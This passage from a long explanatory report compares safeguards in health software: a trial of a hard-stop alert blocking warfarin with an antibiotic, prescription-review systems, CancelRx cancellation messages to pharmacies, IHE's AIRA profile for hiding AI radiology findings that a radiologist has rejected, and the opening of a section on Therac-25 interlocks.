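At first, the ethics board questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the half of clinicians in the comparison group, because its members were so sure the alert would work. They approved the trial on condition that the researchers check every month for patients who had missed either drug.

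Those checks found four cases in the block group. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic to prevent an infection. Two others had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three. If all four were among the 52 patients whose orders triggered the block, the block disrupted necessary treatment for one in 13 of them. The board ended the trial on February 13, 2007, about a month early.

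Accounts differ on whether the block harmed anyone. Penn Medicine said none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". The trial's registry entry, *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, gives "four adverse events encountered" as the reason for stopping. The researchers reviewed the patients' records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, which largely resolves the disagreement. The four patients missed treatment they needed, which is a harm in one sense, but there is no evidence that it injured them. Four cases are too few to show that such delays are safe.

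David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was most concerned about the missed antibiotic, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. In an editorial published with the trial, he noted that the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections and argued that going without it was riskier for these patients than its interaction with warfarin.

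Strom thought the clinicians had probably been distracted partway through ordering and never called the pharmacy. A blocked order may never have reached the pharmacy, in which case no pharmacist had a reason to ask about it. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying access by default depends on people noticing a mistaken refusal quickly. In this trial, the doctor saw the refusal but the patient was the one who needed the drug, and the mistake could go uncorrected for three days.

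The hospitals abandoned the block and went back to telephone calls from pharmacists.

### An alert that only required a response

In the same month, the team began a second trial with a milder alert. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings about combining warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, painkillers such as ibuprofen that can also cause bleeding. One group saw the commercial ordering software's passive message, and the other saw a customized alert that required a response. Syfrah (2009), a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the response as a "reason for override".

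The customized alert did no better than the passive one over 16 months. After adjustment, the odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the customized alert, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.16. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a 31% reduction in the odds to slightly more than a doubling.

| | Warfarin and the antibiotic | Warfarin and anti-inflammatory drugs |
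|---|---|---|
| New alert | Blocked the order, with two exits | Asked for a reason |
| Comparison | Telephone call from a pharmacist | Passive message |
| Drug not reordered, new alert | 111 of 194 (57.2%) | 114 of 464 (25%) |
| Drug not reordered, comparison | 20 of 148 (13.5%) | 154 of 560 (28%) |

Neither trial compared a hard stop with a soft stop, and the drugs and comparison groups differed. Still, a doctor can often replace ibuprofen with another painkiller, while warfarin was much harder to replace in 2006. The anti-inflammatory alert should therefore have been easier to follow, so the block is the more likely explanation for the larger effect. Having to give a reason adds work, but a doctor who intends to continue can still do so by giving one.

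### Hard stops in other hospitals

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Most found improvements, both in what clinicians did and in outcomes, but this count does not show how large the improvements were.

Bresnick reports in *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* that only four of the reviewed studies compared hard stops with soft stops. Three favored hard stops, and the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None compared rates of adverse events, so the review could not show whether the delays in Philadelphia were unusual.

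The review also found that some clinicians worked around the blocks. At one hospital, a note template would not let doctors continue until they had recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Doctors avoided the template, and documentation did not improve. Researchers in another study suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. A false value is worse than an ordinary override because it can mislead the next person who reads the record.

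Clinicians accepted hard stops more readily when hospitals involved them in the design and responded quickly to complaints. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices also advises that doctors and pharmacists should help decide where to put hard stops, according to PSNet's summary, *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023). In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, clinicians in Boston told interviewers that they would tolerate more interruption for more serious risks.

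A block is easier to justify when wrongly refusing an order does little harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes an earlier project that blocked repeat orders for more than 1,200 laboratory tests unless the doctor called the laboratory. Doctors called after only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. Doctors could have called so rarely because few repeats were necessary or because calling was too much trouble. Which explanation is right matters little for most duplicate blood tests but a great deal for an urgent antibiotic.

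The Philadelphia delays are still commonly cited as a warning. For example, a 2025 review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, cites them when it urges designers to watch for unintended consequences.

### Exceptions that are too slow or too easy

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged during 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Doctors could ignore a reminder. After a warning, they had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and at the mandatory level they had to revise it. The share of flagged prescriptions that the hospital did not issue was 0.99% for reminders, 54.2% for warnings and 96.91% at the mandatory level.

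These percentages do not isolate the effect of blocking, because the hospital used different levels for different problems. A single dosing problem with one nasal spray accounted for 15,113 of the 40,877 prescriptions the hospital did not issue. The percentages also do not measure how many of those patients needed the drug as the doctor first prescribed it.

The Shanghai system gives doctors a fast, recorded way to make exceptions, but it is a weak safeguard. When doctors documented a reason, the hospital issued the prescription 97% of the time. If a doctor gives a reason after a warning and a pharmacist is online, the prescription goes to the pharmacist. The system fails open, releasing the prescription if the pharmacist does not respond within 30 seconds. Time ran out on 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to pharmacists, and the hospital issued 221 of those 295.

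A doctor there can override even a pharmacist's refusal by documenting another reason. Doctors did so 60 times, and the hospital issued 58 of those prescriptions. By contrast, in the system described in *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system*, a pharmacist's refusal of an unusual dose terminates the order and returns it to the doctor with an explanation. The hospital in *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* sends orders to the nurses' station only after a pharmacist approves them. Both designs let a pharmacist stop an order, but a patient may wait longer if the pharmacist is slow.

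Some systems allow no exceptions at their highest level. *Evaluation of the effect of refined management of prospective prescription review rules* describes one in which doctors cannot appeal a block on a contraindicated prescription. Such a block is reasonable only if the rule has no legitimate exceptions. Strom's example of a suitable hard stop was one that blocks prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Warfarin with the antibiotic was a poor candidate because the hospitals already knew that some patients needed both.

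A better version of the Philadelphia block would let the doctor request an exception for either drug from the same window, without needing to remember to phone. A pharmacist would receive the request with the patient's details and the doctor's reason, and the software would record who approved it. For urgent treatment, the hospital would need someone available to answer within minutes. Doctors could skip this step for a short list of recognized exceptions, as they could for pneumonia, though the hospital should check whether they start choosing a listed exception just to get past the block.

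The software should also keep the blocked order on a list until someone approves it, replaces it or decides that the patient doesn't need the drug. If nobody does so within a set time, a pharmacist should call the doctor. The 30-second limit in Shanghai instead releases the prescription. A pharmacist's call would have reached the doctor who was distracted halfway through an order, and the list would have given the hospital a daily count of patients still waiting for a drug, which the ten-minute measure could not provide.

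## Cancelled prescriptions that pharmacies still dispense

Cancelled prescriptions show how often an instruction to stop, entered in one system, reaches the system that acts. Researchers can compare when a clinic ended a prescription with when a pharmacy sold the drug. The comparison with rejected software recommendations is imperfect, because a doctor who stops a patient's blood-pressure tablets is changing her own earlier decision.

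### Two records of one prescription

A pharmacy fills an electronic prescription, and any refills, from its own copy. *Automatic Errors* (Lourenco, Bursua and Groo, 2016) describes five cases in which pharmacies dispensed drugs that doctors had stopped. The prescribing software sent new prescriptions and refills to the pharmacy, but not discontinuations.

Adrienne Allen, a physician in Massachusetts, began studying the problem after a patient came back still taking a drug that Allen had discontinued. In an interview with ACP Internist, *‘Discontinued’ medications a problem when using EHRs* (2013), she said doctors assume the pharmacy knows because the electronic record often prompts them for a reason when they stop a drug, which gives the impression that the information is being passed on.

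Somebody had to telephone or fax the pharmacy to cancel a prescription. *CancelRx*, by Chui, Brown and colleagues, describes how this worked at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The software put a task in a shared inbox folder for the clinic's medical assistants. Some of them called about every patient, some called only about drugs they considered important, and some did not know the folder existed.

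Other prescribers typed the instruction to stop an old drug into a text field of a new prescription. In *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018) searched 1.4 million new prescriptions for such notes, which they considered a misuse of the new-prescription message. A typed note has no effect until someone at the pharmacy reads it and finds the old prescription.

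### How often pharmacies dispense stopped drugs

Papers on this problem often say that pharmacies dispense 1.5% to 5% of discontinued drugs and that 34% of those dispensed meet criteria for a high risk of harm. Both figures need explanation.

The 1.5% comes from Allen's study of a large Massachusetts group practice, described in Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacies Sometimes Dispense Discontinued Medications*. The study covered 83,902 discontinuations of long-term drugs for blood pressure, clotting, diabetes and cholesterol, excluding any drug that a doctor reordered within 48 hours. The practice's own pharmacies dispensed 1,218 of these drugs during the next 12 months. The researchers had no dispensing data for the just under half of potential participants who used outside pharmacies. Allen expected the rate at those pharmacies to be the same or higher.

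The upper figure, 5%, appears to come from Michigan Medicine, where a prescriber had already discontinued 526 of the 10,649 electronic prescriptions that patients collected (4.9%). It isn't comparable with the 1.5%, which is a share of discontinued prescriptions. *Incidence and cost of medications dispensed despite electronic medical record discontinuation* (Baranowski, Peterson and colleagues, 2015) counted patients rather than prescriptions, and found that 223 of 7,406 patients (3%) in another Wisconsin health system received a discontinued drug. Incidence was highest at mail-service pharmacies (5.3%). All three studies found that pharmacies dispensed discontinued prescriptions, but their rates measure different things and can't be combined into a single range of 1.5% to 5%.

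The 34% also comes from Allen's study, in which 416 of the 1,218 dispensed drugs met the researchers' definition of high risk. The researchers reviewed the charts for those 416 and found potential harm in 50, or 12%. The 50 cases were 18 clinical reactions, 17 abnormal laboratory results, and 15 duplicate supplies or drugs dispensed despite a recorded allergy. Allen told ACP Internist that, by extrapolation, about 12% of the wrongly dispensed drugs had associated harm, but the riskiest cases are a poor basis for extrapolating to the rest. The 50 cases are 4% of all the wrongly dispensed drugs, which is a minimum because nobody reviewed the other charts.

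### How CancelRx works

CancelRx is a standard electronic message that a clinic's record system sends to a pharmacy to cancel a prescription. It usually travels through Surescripts, the company whose network also carries new prescriptions between American clinics and pharmacies. Suppose a doctor stops lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, because it makes her patient cough, and the pharmacy still has three refills on file. At UW Health the process was as follows:

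1. The doctor ends the prescription in the clinic's record and indicates that the pharmacy should know.
2. The record system sends a cancel message with the identification number of the original electronic prescription.
3. The pharmacy's software looks for the same number in its own records.
4. If it finds the prescription, it deactivates it, which removes the refills and locks the record so that staff cannot sell the drug.
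5. The software sends a reply telling the clinic that the cancellation succeeded.

If the software cannot match a cancel message to a prescription, the prescription stays as it was until a pharmacist finds it by hand. Watterson, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *CancelRx implementation*, observed pharmacists at three UW Health pharmacies three months after the system went live. The pharmacists had to match four of 48 cancel messages manually. If a pharmacist cannot find the prescription either, she selects "No Match Found" and the clinic receives a "Denied" reply. Common reasons are that the prescription is many years old or another pharmacy has taken it over.

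If the pharmacy denies a cancellation or has not turned on CancelRx, the cancellation becomes a task in the clinic's inbox. The difficult cases therefore go back to the medical assistants, some of whom still did not know about the inbox folder after CancelRx was introduced.

Some cancellations arrive before pharmacy staff have finished entering the prescription, according to a Walgreens manager quoted by Surescripts in 2021. Others may arrive when the tablets are already in a bag waiting for the patient. In the Michigan study, prescribers had stopped 239 of the 526 drugs after the pharmacist's final check but before the patient collected them. A cancellation at that stage works only if it blocks the sale, as UW Health's locked record does.

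If the patient has already collected the lisinopril, cancelling the prescription can stop further refills, but somebody still has to tell the patient to stop taking the tablets at home. Allen recommended giving patients a printed list of their current drugs to compare with what the pharmacy hands them.

### What changed after CancelRx

UW Health turned on CancelRx in October 2017. Chui and colleagues compared weekly figures for the year before and the year after, counting a discontinuation as successful if the drug was also discontinued in the pharmacy's software within 72 hours. The share of successful discontinuations rose immediately from 34% to 93% and stayed there. Before the change, clinic staff took 12 hours on average to notify the pharmacy, according to *Health tool significantly reduces medication over-prescription, improving patient safety* (Ginder-Vogel, 2021).

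The 34% may be somewhat too low, because the researchers may have missed some successful cancellations. Few of the earlier records had a shared identification number, so the researchers had to match them on details such as drug name and patient sex. But a jump of nearly 60 percentage points just when the switch happened is hard to attribute to anything but the switch itself.

This result measures whether two records agree, not whether patients received drugs that had been discontinued. Before CancelRx, about two thirds of the discontinued prescriptions stayed active at the pharmacy, but many had no refills left or were for short courses of antibiotics. Some of the 7% of cancellations that still failed with CancelRx were for prescriptions that had already expired.

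Researchers at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore used pharmacy sales to measure how often drugs were dispensed after their prescriptions were discontinued. They began with a pilot at one practice, comparing three months before CancelRx with the same three months a year later. *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* (Pitts and colleagues, 2023) then examined 53,298 discontinued prescriptions across the health system. It counted a drug as dispensed after discontinuation if the pharmacy sold it between one minute and six months later.

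| Study | What the researchers counted | Before CancelRx | After CancelRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chui and colleagues | Prescriptions also ended at the pharmacy within 72 hours | 34% | 93% |
| Johns Hopkins pilot | Prescriptions sold after discontinuation | 42 of 392 (10.7%) | 0 of 387 |
| Pitts and colleagues | Prescriptions sold after discontinuation | 2,162 of 27,171 (8.0%) | 369 of 26,127 (1.4%) |

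The larger study found a reduction of about 82%, again immediate and lasting. It had no comparison group of clinics without CancelRx, so another change at the same time could have contributed, though a sudden and lasting drop makes that less likely. All the pharmacies in the Wisconsin and Johns Hopkins studies belonged to the same health system as the clinics, so results may be worse when a clinic sends cancellations to an unrelated pharmacy chain.

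Many of the remaining sales may have involved prescriptions the clinic sent no message about. In the second period, 3,684 discontinuations (14.1%) produced no CancelRx transaction. If pharmacies sold those prescriptions at the old rate of 8%, they would account for about 293 of the 369 sales. This estimate is rough, since prescriptions without a message may differ from the rest, but it suggests that sending messages for more discontinuations would prevent more sales than improving the matching.

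### Cancellations that nobody intended

The pilot's zero looks less impressive after a review of the patients' charts. Before CancelRx, pharmacies sold 42 drugs after they had been discontinued, but only 15 of these had a note showing that the prescriber meant to stop them. Doctors may still have wanted patients to take some of the other 27, in which case the missing cancellation message may have benefited those patients.

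After CancelRx was introduced, prescribers reordered 49 of the 387 discontinued drugs within 120 days, and the chart review suggested that 10 of those cancellations might have been unintentional. CancelRx therefore prevented perhaps 15 clearly unwanted sales per 390 or so prescriptions and may have cancelled about 10 prescriptions that patients needed. The numbers are small, and poor note-keeping could explain part of both figures, but not every prevented sale can be assumed to be a prevented error.

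Clinicians also end prescriptions for reasons other than stopping a drug. They remove old entries to tidy the medication list, or delete a prescription to replace it with an identical one. Before CancelRx, these changes usually had no effect outside the clinic. The CancelRx message did not include a reason, and one pharmacist told Watterson and colleagues that she checked the patient's record after every message to find out, "Is it really canceled?"

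Few pharmacists kept that up. They now received 20 to 50 cancellations a week, up from three to five, and considered most of them useless. Managers thought about switching CancelRx off. Nine months after the launch, many pharmacists just clicked to clear each matched message. This resembles the alert fatigue seen with drug warnings, except that a matched drug stays cancelled even if the pharmacist ignores the message. That protects the patient if the doctor meant to stop the drug, but if she cancelled it by mistake, the pharmacist misses a chance to catch the error.

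Staff at UW Health could not reverse a cancellation. Chui and colleagues report that this caused problems when patients left the hospital with two prescriptions, one for immediate use and one for their usual pharmacy, and a clinician cancelled one of them too early or by accident.

*The Power of Pharmacy Standards* (2025), a sheet from NCPDP, which maintains the CancelRx standard, cites the pilot as showing that pharmacies dispensed none of the drugs cancelled with CancelRx. It doesn't mention the possible unintended cancellations or the 1.4% in the later, much larger study.

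### Use in 2025 and 2026

*CancelRx case study* notes that the US government included CancelRx in its 2015 certification criteria for health software. But Michelle Chui said in 2021 that many health systems had not turned it on, and Healio's *CancelRx linked to immediate persistent reduction in medication dispensing* (2023) quotes Pitts and her colleagues describing it as "underused".

Surescripts counted 277.8 million CancelRx requests from clinicians in 2025. NCPDP reports 2.6 billion electronic prescriptions for 2024, or roughly nine for every cancellation request. The number of requests does not show how many discontinuations still produce no message, or how many requests pharmacies match to a prescription.

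Transfers between pharmacies are also increasing. Surescripts (2026) reports more than 542,000 electronic transfers in January 2026, more than double the number in 2025. A pharmacy can reply "Denied" to a cancellation request because it has transferred the prescription, so clinics may need to follow more prescriptions to a second pharmacy.

### Why a stop message is weaker than a hold

CancelRx makes a cancellation much more likely to reach the pharmacy, but the pharmacy still fills the prescription if no cancellation arrives. If the network loses the message about the lisinopril, or the software cannot match it to the prescription, the three refills stay available. In Wisconsin they would expire after a year, whereas some treatment machines need their permission to run renewed far more often. Similarly, if a radiologist rejects a finding that software has already sent to an image archive,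 the finding stays visible unless a second message hides it.

Under a hold, the pharmacy would have to confirm before each sale that the lisinopril prescription was still active. Its software could check the clinic's record and block the sale if it got no response. A lost cancellation message could then no longer lead to a sale, as it can with CancelRx, because the pharmacy would check the doctor's decision directly.

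Keeping prescriptions in one shared place would partly solve the problem. Pharmacists surveyed in *Community pharmacists' views on the implementation of a national electronic prescription transfer* asked for a "pull" system, in which the pharmacy retrieves a prescription when the patient wants it, instead of one in which the doctor's office sends it to a chosen pharmacy. One of them hoped this would also avoid duplicates. A doctor could then cancel an uncollected prescription by changing a single record. But if the pharmacy stored its own copy with the refills after the first visit, it could still dispense those refills after the doctor cancelled the prescription.

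A hold also has to control whether the prescription is released. At the Shanghai hospital where pharmacists reviewed prescriptions before release, Tang and colleagues found that doctors accepted 160 refusals, but the hospital still issued 23 of those prescriptions. Doctors may have corrected some of them first.

The argument against holding every prescription is that most patients collecting a drug are supposed to have it. A failed check could delay treatment for any patient, whereas a failed cancel message can hurt only those whose doctor stopped a drug. If the check failed for one in a thousand of the 2.6 billion electronic prescriptions, 2.6 million would be delayed in a year. Every accidental cancellation in a clinic's medication list would also block the drug's next sale. The Philadelphia trial showed that a patient can wait a long time for treatment when nobody notices that a block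 was a mistake.

For most drugs, a cancel message with a reliable reply is probably better than a hold. The clinic's software should keep each cancellation open until the pharmacy confirms it, and a named person should call the pharmacy about any that are denied or unanswered. A hold makes more sense for the few drugs where one more supply could do serious harm, provided a pharmacist can reach a prescriber while the patient is still at the counter.

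## Radiology findings that a radiologist has rejected

When software analyses a medical scan, each finding it proposes, such as an 8-millimetre nodule in the right lung, is a recommendation that a radiologist can reject. By the time the radiologist rejects it, the finding has often reached several other systems.

### Where an AI finding goes

An AI program typically receives a copy of a new scan, analyses it and sends its findings to the hospital's image archive, which stores them with the images. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), a body that specifies how health systems exchange data, describes these exchanges in specifications called profiles. In IHE's *AI Results* profile, a finding can be a statement (such as that a collapsed lung is present), a measurement, a location or the outline of a nodule. The archive supplies findings to the viewers in which doctors look at scans. It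 can also supply them to other software, including decision support systems, clinical databases and programs that create reports.

Some programs also send findings outside the archive. A program that detects bleeding in the brain may move the scan to the top of the radiologist's worklist or send a notification to a doctor's phone. These messages are useful because they go out before a radiologist has read the scan, but this also means that nobody has checked them.

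The radiologist then reads the scan and writes a report, and her reporting software may already have put the AI program's measurements into the draft. The referring doctor, who ordered the scan, receives the report and can usually open the images too. *AIGI* (Kämmerer, 2025), a set of slides by a manager at an imaging-software company, shows this workflow with a question mark next to the referring doctor's access to AI results. A referring doctor who can see those results may find a nodule marked on the scan that the report doesn't mention, and can't tell whether the radiologist rejected it or missed it.

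### How AIRA hides a rejected finding

A 2024 test event in Trieste, where nine organizations tried to fit AI programs into radiologists' reporting work, showed the need for a way to communicate which findings a radiologist had assessed. IHE published a profile for this, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)*, on June 12, 2025. It is a trial version, so vendors can implement and test it, but IHE may still change the text.

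Under AIRA, an assessor gives each finding a status. The assessor is usually a radiologist but can be a program. The finding can be accepted, modified or rejected, and there are also statuses for findings that the assessor could not judge, did not assess, or added because the AI program had missed them. IHE calls the accepted, modified and added findings "confirmed". The assessment software then does the following:

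1. It stores a replacement file that contains only the confirmed findings.
2. It stores an assessment record with the status of every finding, including the rejected ones.
3. It sends the archive a rejection note that identifies the original file.

Hospitals had a use for rejection notes before AIRA. IHE's *Reject Analysis & Monitoring (RAM)* (2025) describes how staff use them to keep unusable images, such as badly overexposed X-rays, out of clinical work. The archive omits a rejected image from the results of ordinary queries but often keeps it for legal reasons and quality reviews. If an image is poor but still usable, staff can instead attach a "quality note", and the archive continues to supply the image as before.

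The archive has a separate address, used for quality checks, that returns both rejected and current files. IHE requires viewing software to let a hospital restrict this access to particular users.

### A scan with three findings

Suppose an AI program marks three nodules on a chest scan and stores them in one file, file A. The radiologist accepts the first nodule, which measures 8 millimetres. She corrects the diameter of the second from 12 millimetres to 9. The third is a blood vessel that looks round in cross-section, so she rejects it. The medical details are invented, but one of IHE's examples includes the same three decisions.

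The assessment software creates file B, which contains the 8-millimetre nodule and the corrected 9-millimetre one. The assessment record points to file B for both nodules and to file A for the vessel. The rejection note then causes the archive to hide file A. When a lung specialist opens the scan the following week, her viewer receives file B and shows two nodules. A quality reviewer with the right access can still open file A and see that the program mistook a vessel for a nodule.

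The rejection note hides all of file A, including the two real nodules, so the specialist depends on file B for those. If the network loses the note, the archive has both files and the specialist may see the vessel marked as a nodule. This would be a fail-open fault, like a prescription that stays active when a cancel message fails. If the note arrives but file B does not, she sees no AI findings at all. Both failures are inferences from the sequence of messages, and IHE does not report that either has happened.

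The radiologist can reject the vessel separately only if each finding in file A has its own identifier, which the imaging standard does not require in every format. Assessment software can sometimes add missing identifiers beforehand. But if the AI program delivered its findings as a PDF or a screen capture, the radiologist has to accept or reject all of them together, so she must either hide two real nodules or leave the vessel on display.

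Hiding a finding can also do harm if the radiologist was wrong. If the "vessel" was a small cancer, a colleague who opens the scan for comparison a year later will not normally see that the program had marked it. IHE notes in RAM that a review may find a rejected image was usable, and it has a process for reversing rejections. Such a process can help with a rejected finding only if somebody looks at the finding again.

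### Findings that nobody has assessed

AIRA hides findings only after an assessment. Before the radiologist reads the chest scan, the archive may supply file A to anyone who can open the images. IHE lets each hospital decide who may see unassessed findings, and mentions the EU AI Act as one possible reason to restrict access. It suggests that hospitals could hide these findings from users outside the department that made the scan, perhaps with an exception for emergencies.

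*AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)*, the proposal by Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), uses "approval" in its title where the published profile uses "assessment". "Assessment" is more accurate because a finding does not have to wait for anyone's approval.

A hospital that held every finding until a radiologist had assessed it would lose the benefit of urgent notifications. A suspected bleed in the brain has to reach the emergency team quickly, and if it is a false alarm, the team spends a few minutes looking at a scan. A suspected lung nodule can normally wait for the radiologist. It is probably sensible to hold routine findings and release urgent ones to a small group, clearly labelled as unchecked.

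Findings can also lack a status when the radiologist assesses only part of a file. Suppose she accepts the 8-millimetre nodule but stops before looking at the other two findings. AIRA is inconsistent about what should happen to them. By default, file B contains only confirmed findings, so both would disappear along with the original file, though a hospital can configure the software to keep them. Under another passage, the software would remove rejected and modified findings and keep all others, including these two. When a hospital assesses findings to monitor the program's performance, IHE treats a finding as accepted unless the reviewer marked it incorrect.

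If a radiologist doesn't respond to a finding, it can therefore be hidden, left visible or counted as correct. Hiding it by default is reasonable for a specialist who wants to see only what a radiologist has confirmed, but it could hide a real nodule that the radiologist never looked at. Vendors who follow different passages could also build products that behave differently.

IHE also allows automated assessment, in which software makes the decision by comparing the radiologist's written report with the AI findings. If the report doesn't mention a nodule, the software might record it as rejected even if the radiologist considered it real but too minor to include. Files from an automated assessment are labeled "unverified", so later users can tell that no person confirmed the decision.

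### Copies that stay visible

The rejection note changes how the archive answers later queries. It doesn't recall anything that the archive or the AI program has already sent. In the chest scan example, the mistaken nodule could be in any of these places:

| Where the mistaken nodule appears | What happens after the rejection | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, ordinary query | The archive hides it | IHE requires this |
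| Archive, quality check | Authorized users can still see it | IHE requires this |
| Viewer that has already loaded file A | It probably stays on screen until the viewer reloads | Inference |
| Separate PDF from the AI program | It stays if the assessment software does not handle PDFs | Inference; IHE makes PDF support optional |
| Draft report | It stays unless someone or some software removes it | Inference; report creation is out of scope |
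| Notification on a phone | It stays unless the sender issues a correction | Inference |
| Copy at another hospital | It stays unless that hospital also receives and applies the rejection | Inference |

The draft report is probably the most important of these, because referring doctors rely on it to decide what to do next. IHE explicitly leaves report creation out of AIRA. A vendor can combine AIRA with another IHE profile to bring accepted findings into the report, but AIRA does not require this. If the reporting software inserted "three nodules" before the radiologist assessed the findings, and she then rejects the third nodule in another window, she has to notice and correct the sentence herself.

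IHE says that AI programs that generate PDFs or report text can retrieve the assessed findings and produce a corrected version. This would solve much of the problem for files from the same program, provided the vendor builds the feature and something triggers it after each assessment.

Copies at other hospitals may be harder to correct. In February 2022, IHE wrote in the status notes on its radiology profiles that organizations that share images with each other had not widely adopted the related rules for rejecting and replacing images. That was before AIRA, and practice may have improved since.

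A rejection also applies to a particular file, so it may not last. If the AI program analyses the same scan again and stores a new file, the old note presumably won't hide the vessel in the new file. Two people can also assess the findings at the same time, each working from the files available when they started. IHE does not specify what should happen if one accepts the vessel and the other rejects it.

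Hiding a rejected finding in the archive affects only what people and programs can see. Suppose the referring doctor saw three nodules on Monday and ordered a follow-up scan because of the third. When the radiologist rejects that finding on Tuesday, the archive stops showing it to anyone who looks it up, but the scan still goes ahead because the order is in a different system.

A hospital could also check the report when the radiologist signs it. The reporting software would compare the AI findings in the draft with the latest assessment record and would not release the report while it still contained a rejected finding. AIRA makes this feasible because accepted findings keep their identifiers from file A to file B. The radiologist would still have to read any free text that the software cannot match to an identifier.

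### AIRA in 2026

IHE's *Radiology (RAD) Domain*, a list of current profiles, still showed AIRA as a trial profile in August 2026, with its text unchanged since June 2025. When IHE's radiology committee reviewed its trial profiles on February 5, 2026, it kept AIRA in trial status with the comment "Too New". The same status notes list 13 vendors that tested the AI Results profile between 2022 and 2025, but list no tested product for AIRA.

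Vendors test their products against each other at IHE Connectathons. IHE-Europe reported that AIRA was still open for public comment in the weeks before the 2025 European event. Trial profiles are eligible for testing at later events, and IHE (2026) announced events for October 2026 in North America and Tokyo. Hospitals can look up a company's test results by profile in IHE's public database.

A passed test would show that two products can exchange a rejection note correctly, but not how often rejected findings stay visible in a working hospital. The pharmacy studies measured something similar for cancelled prescriptions by comparing cancellations with sales, but nobody appears to have published such a study of AIRA. Researchers could take a sample of rejected findings and search reports, referral letters and follow-up orders for them.

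### What happens after a radiologist clicks "reject"

At the European Congress of Radiology on March 5, 2026, the AI consultant Sergey Morozov described a pilot project by the radiologist Peter Mildenberger to let colleagues reject AI findings from within the image archive's software when the program is wrong (Carey, 2026, *ECR*). Morozov stressed that somebody then has to check the rejected findings.

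Hugh Harvey, a radiologist at Hardian Health, said that radiologists who use AI see a discrepancy rate of "maybe anywhere up to 5% to 10%" in their reports. The article gives no data to support his estimate. A discrepancy could be a finding the program missed or a measurement that is slightly off, so this is not a rejection rate. Harvey thought that many discrepancies were harmless but that hospitals should collect all of them. If the rate is 10%, a department that uses AI on 200 scans a day could have up to 20 to review.

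Sorting those 20 would take some work because AIRA records that a radiologist rejected a finding, but not how serious the error was. A vessel mistaken for cancer and a trivial mislabelling both appear as "rejected". IHE lists severity levels as an open question and says that product developers, regulators and hospital quality teams might want them.

Some of the audience worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against a radiologist. Harvey answered that trends matter more than single cases. If the whole department disagrees with the program, the program has a problem, but a single radiologist who always disagrees may be at fault herself. This may not reassure the radiologist, particularly as AIRA stores the name of whoever verified each assessment. She could avoid recording a disagreement by leaving the finding unassessed. Under AIRA's default settings, the finding would still disappear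 from the replacement file, so later doctors would see the same thing as if she had rejected it, but the hospital would lose evidence that the program had made a mistake.

Morozov also suggested that monitoring systems could trigger human review or even automated retraining of the AI program. IHE is more cautious about retraining, because AIRA does not define how to ensure that assessments are correct. If radiologists wrongly reject real nodules and a vendor retrains the program on those decisions, the program could learn to miss similar nodules.

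The choice of statistic matters as well. IHE proposes two figures as a basis for alarms. The "prevalence of correct results" is

accepted ÷ (accepted + modified),

and the "prevalence of incorrect results" is

(rejected + modified + added) ÷ (accepted + modified).

The first formula omits rejected findings. If radiologists accept 90 findings, modify 10 and reject 900, it gives a prevalence of correct results of 90%, the same as if they had rejected none. The second formula gives 910%, which would set off an alarm, but a prevalence cannot exceed 100%. A hospital that wants to know how often its radiologists reject AI findings should divide the number rejected by the number assessed, which here is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

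Someone also needs the authority to act on the figure. Morozov recommended a committee that can retrain staff, take problems to the vendor or stop using a program. Harvey added that busy radiologists will not search the documentation for an email address to report a single case, so vendors should let them report it from the screen where they found it.

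## Interlocks in treatment machines, from Therac-25 to infusion pumps

Machines that treat patients directly need interlocks, which make a dangerous action impossible whatever the operator intends, because there may be no time for anyone to object. A radiation machine can deliver a fatal dose in less than a second, whereas a radiologist who rejects a finding usually has hours before anyone treats the patient because of it. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, had too few interlocks and gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

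### What the older machines did in hardware

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumors with either electrons or X-rays. For tumors near the skin, the machine aimed electrons at the patient, and magnets spread the narrow beam. For deeper tumors, the electrons struck a target that produced X-rays, and a filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the current used in electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the machine fired at the X-ray current without the target and filter in place, a concentrated electron beam hit the patient.

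Earlier models guarded against this with hardware, as Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. The Therac-6 and Therac-20 added a computer to machines that hospitals had already used without one, and they kept the original safety hardware. On the Therac-20, separate circuits monitored the electron beam's sweep, and mechanical interlocks checked that the machine was set up safely.

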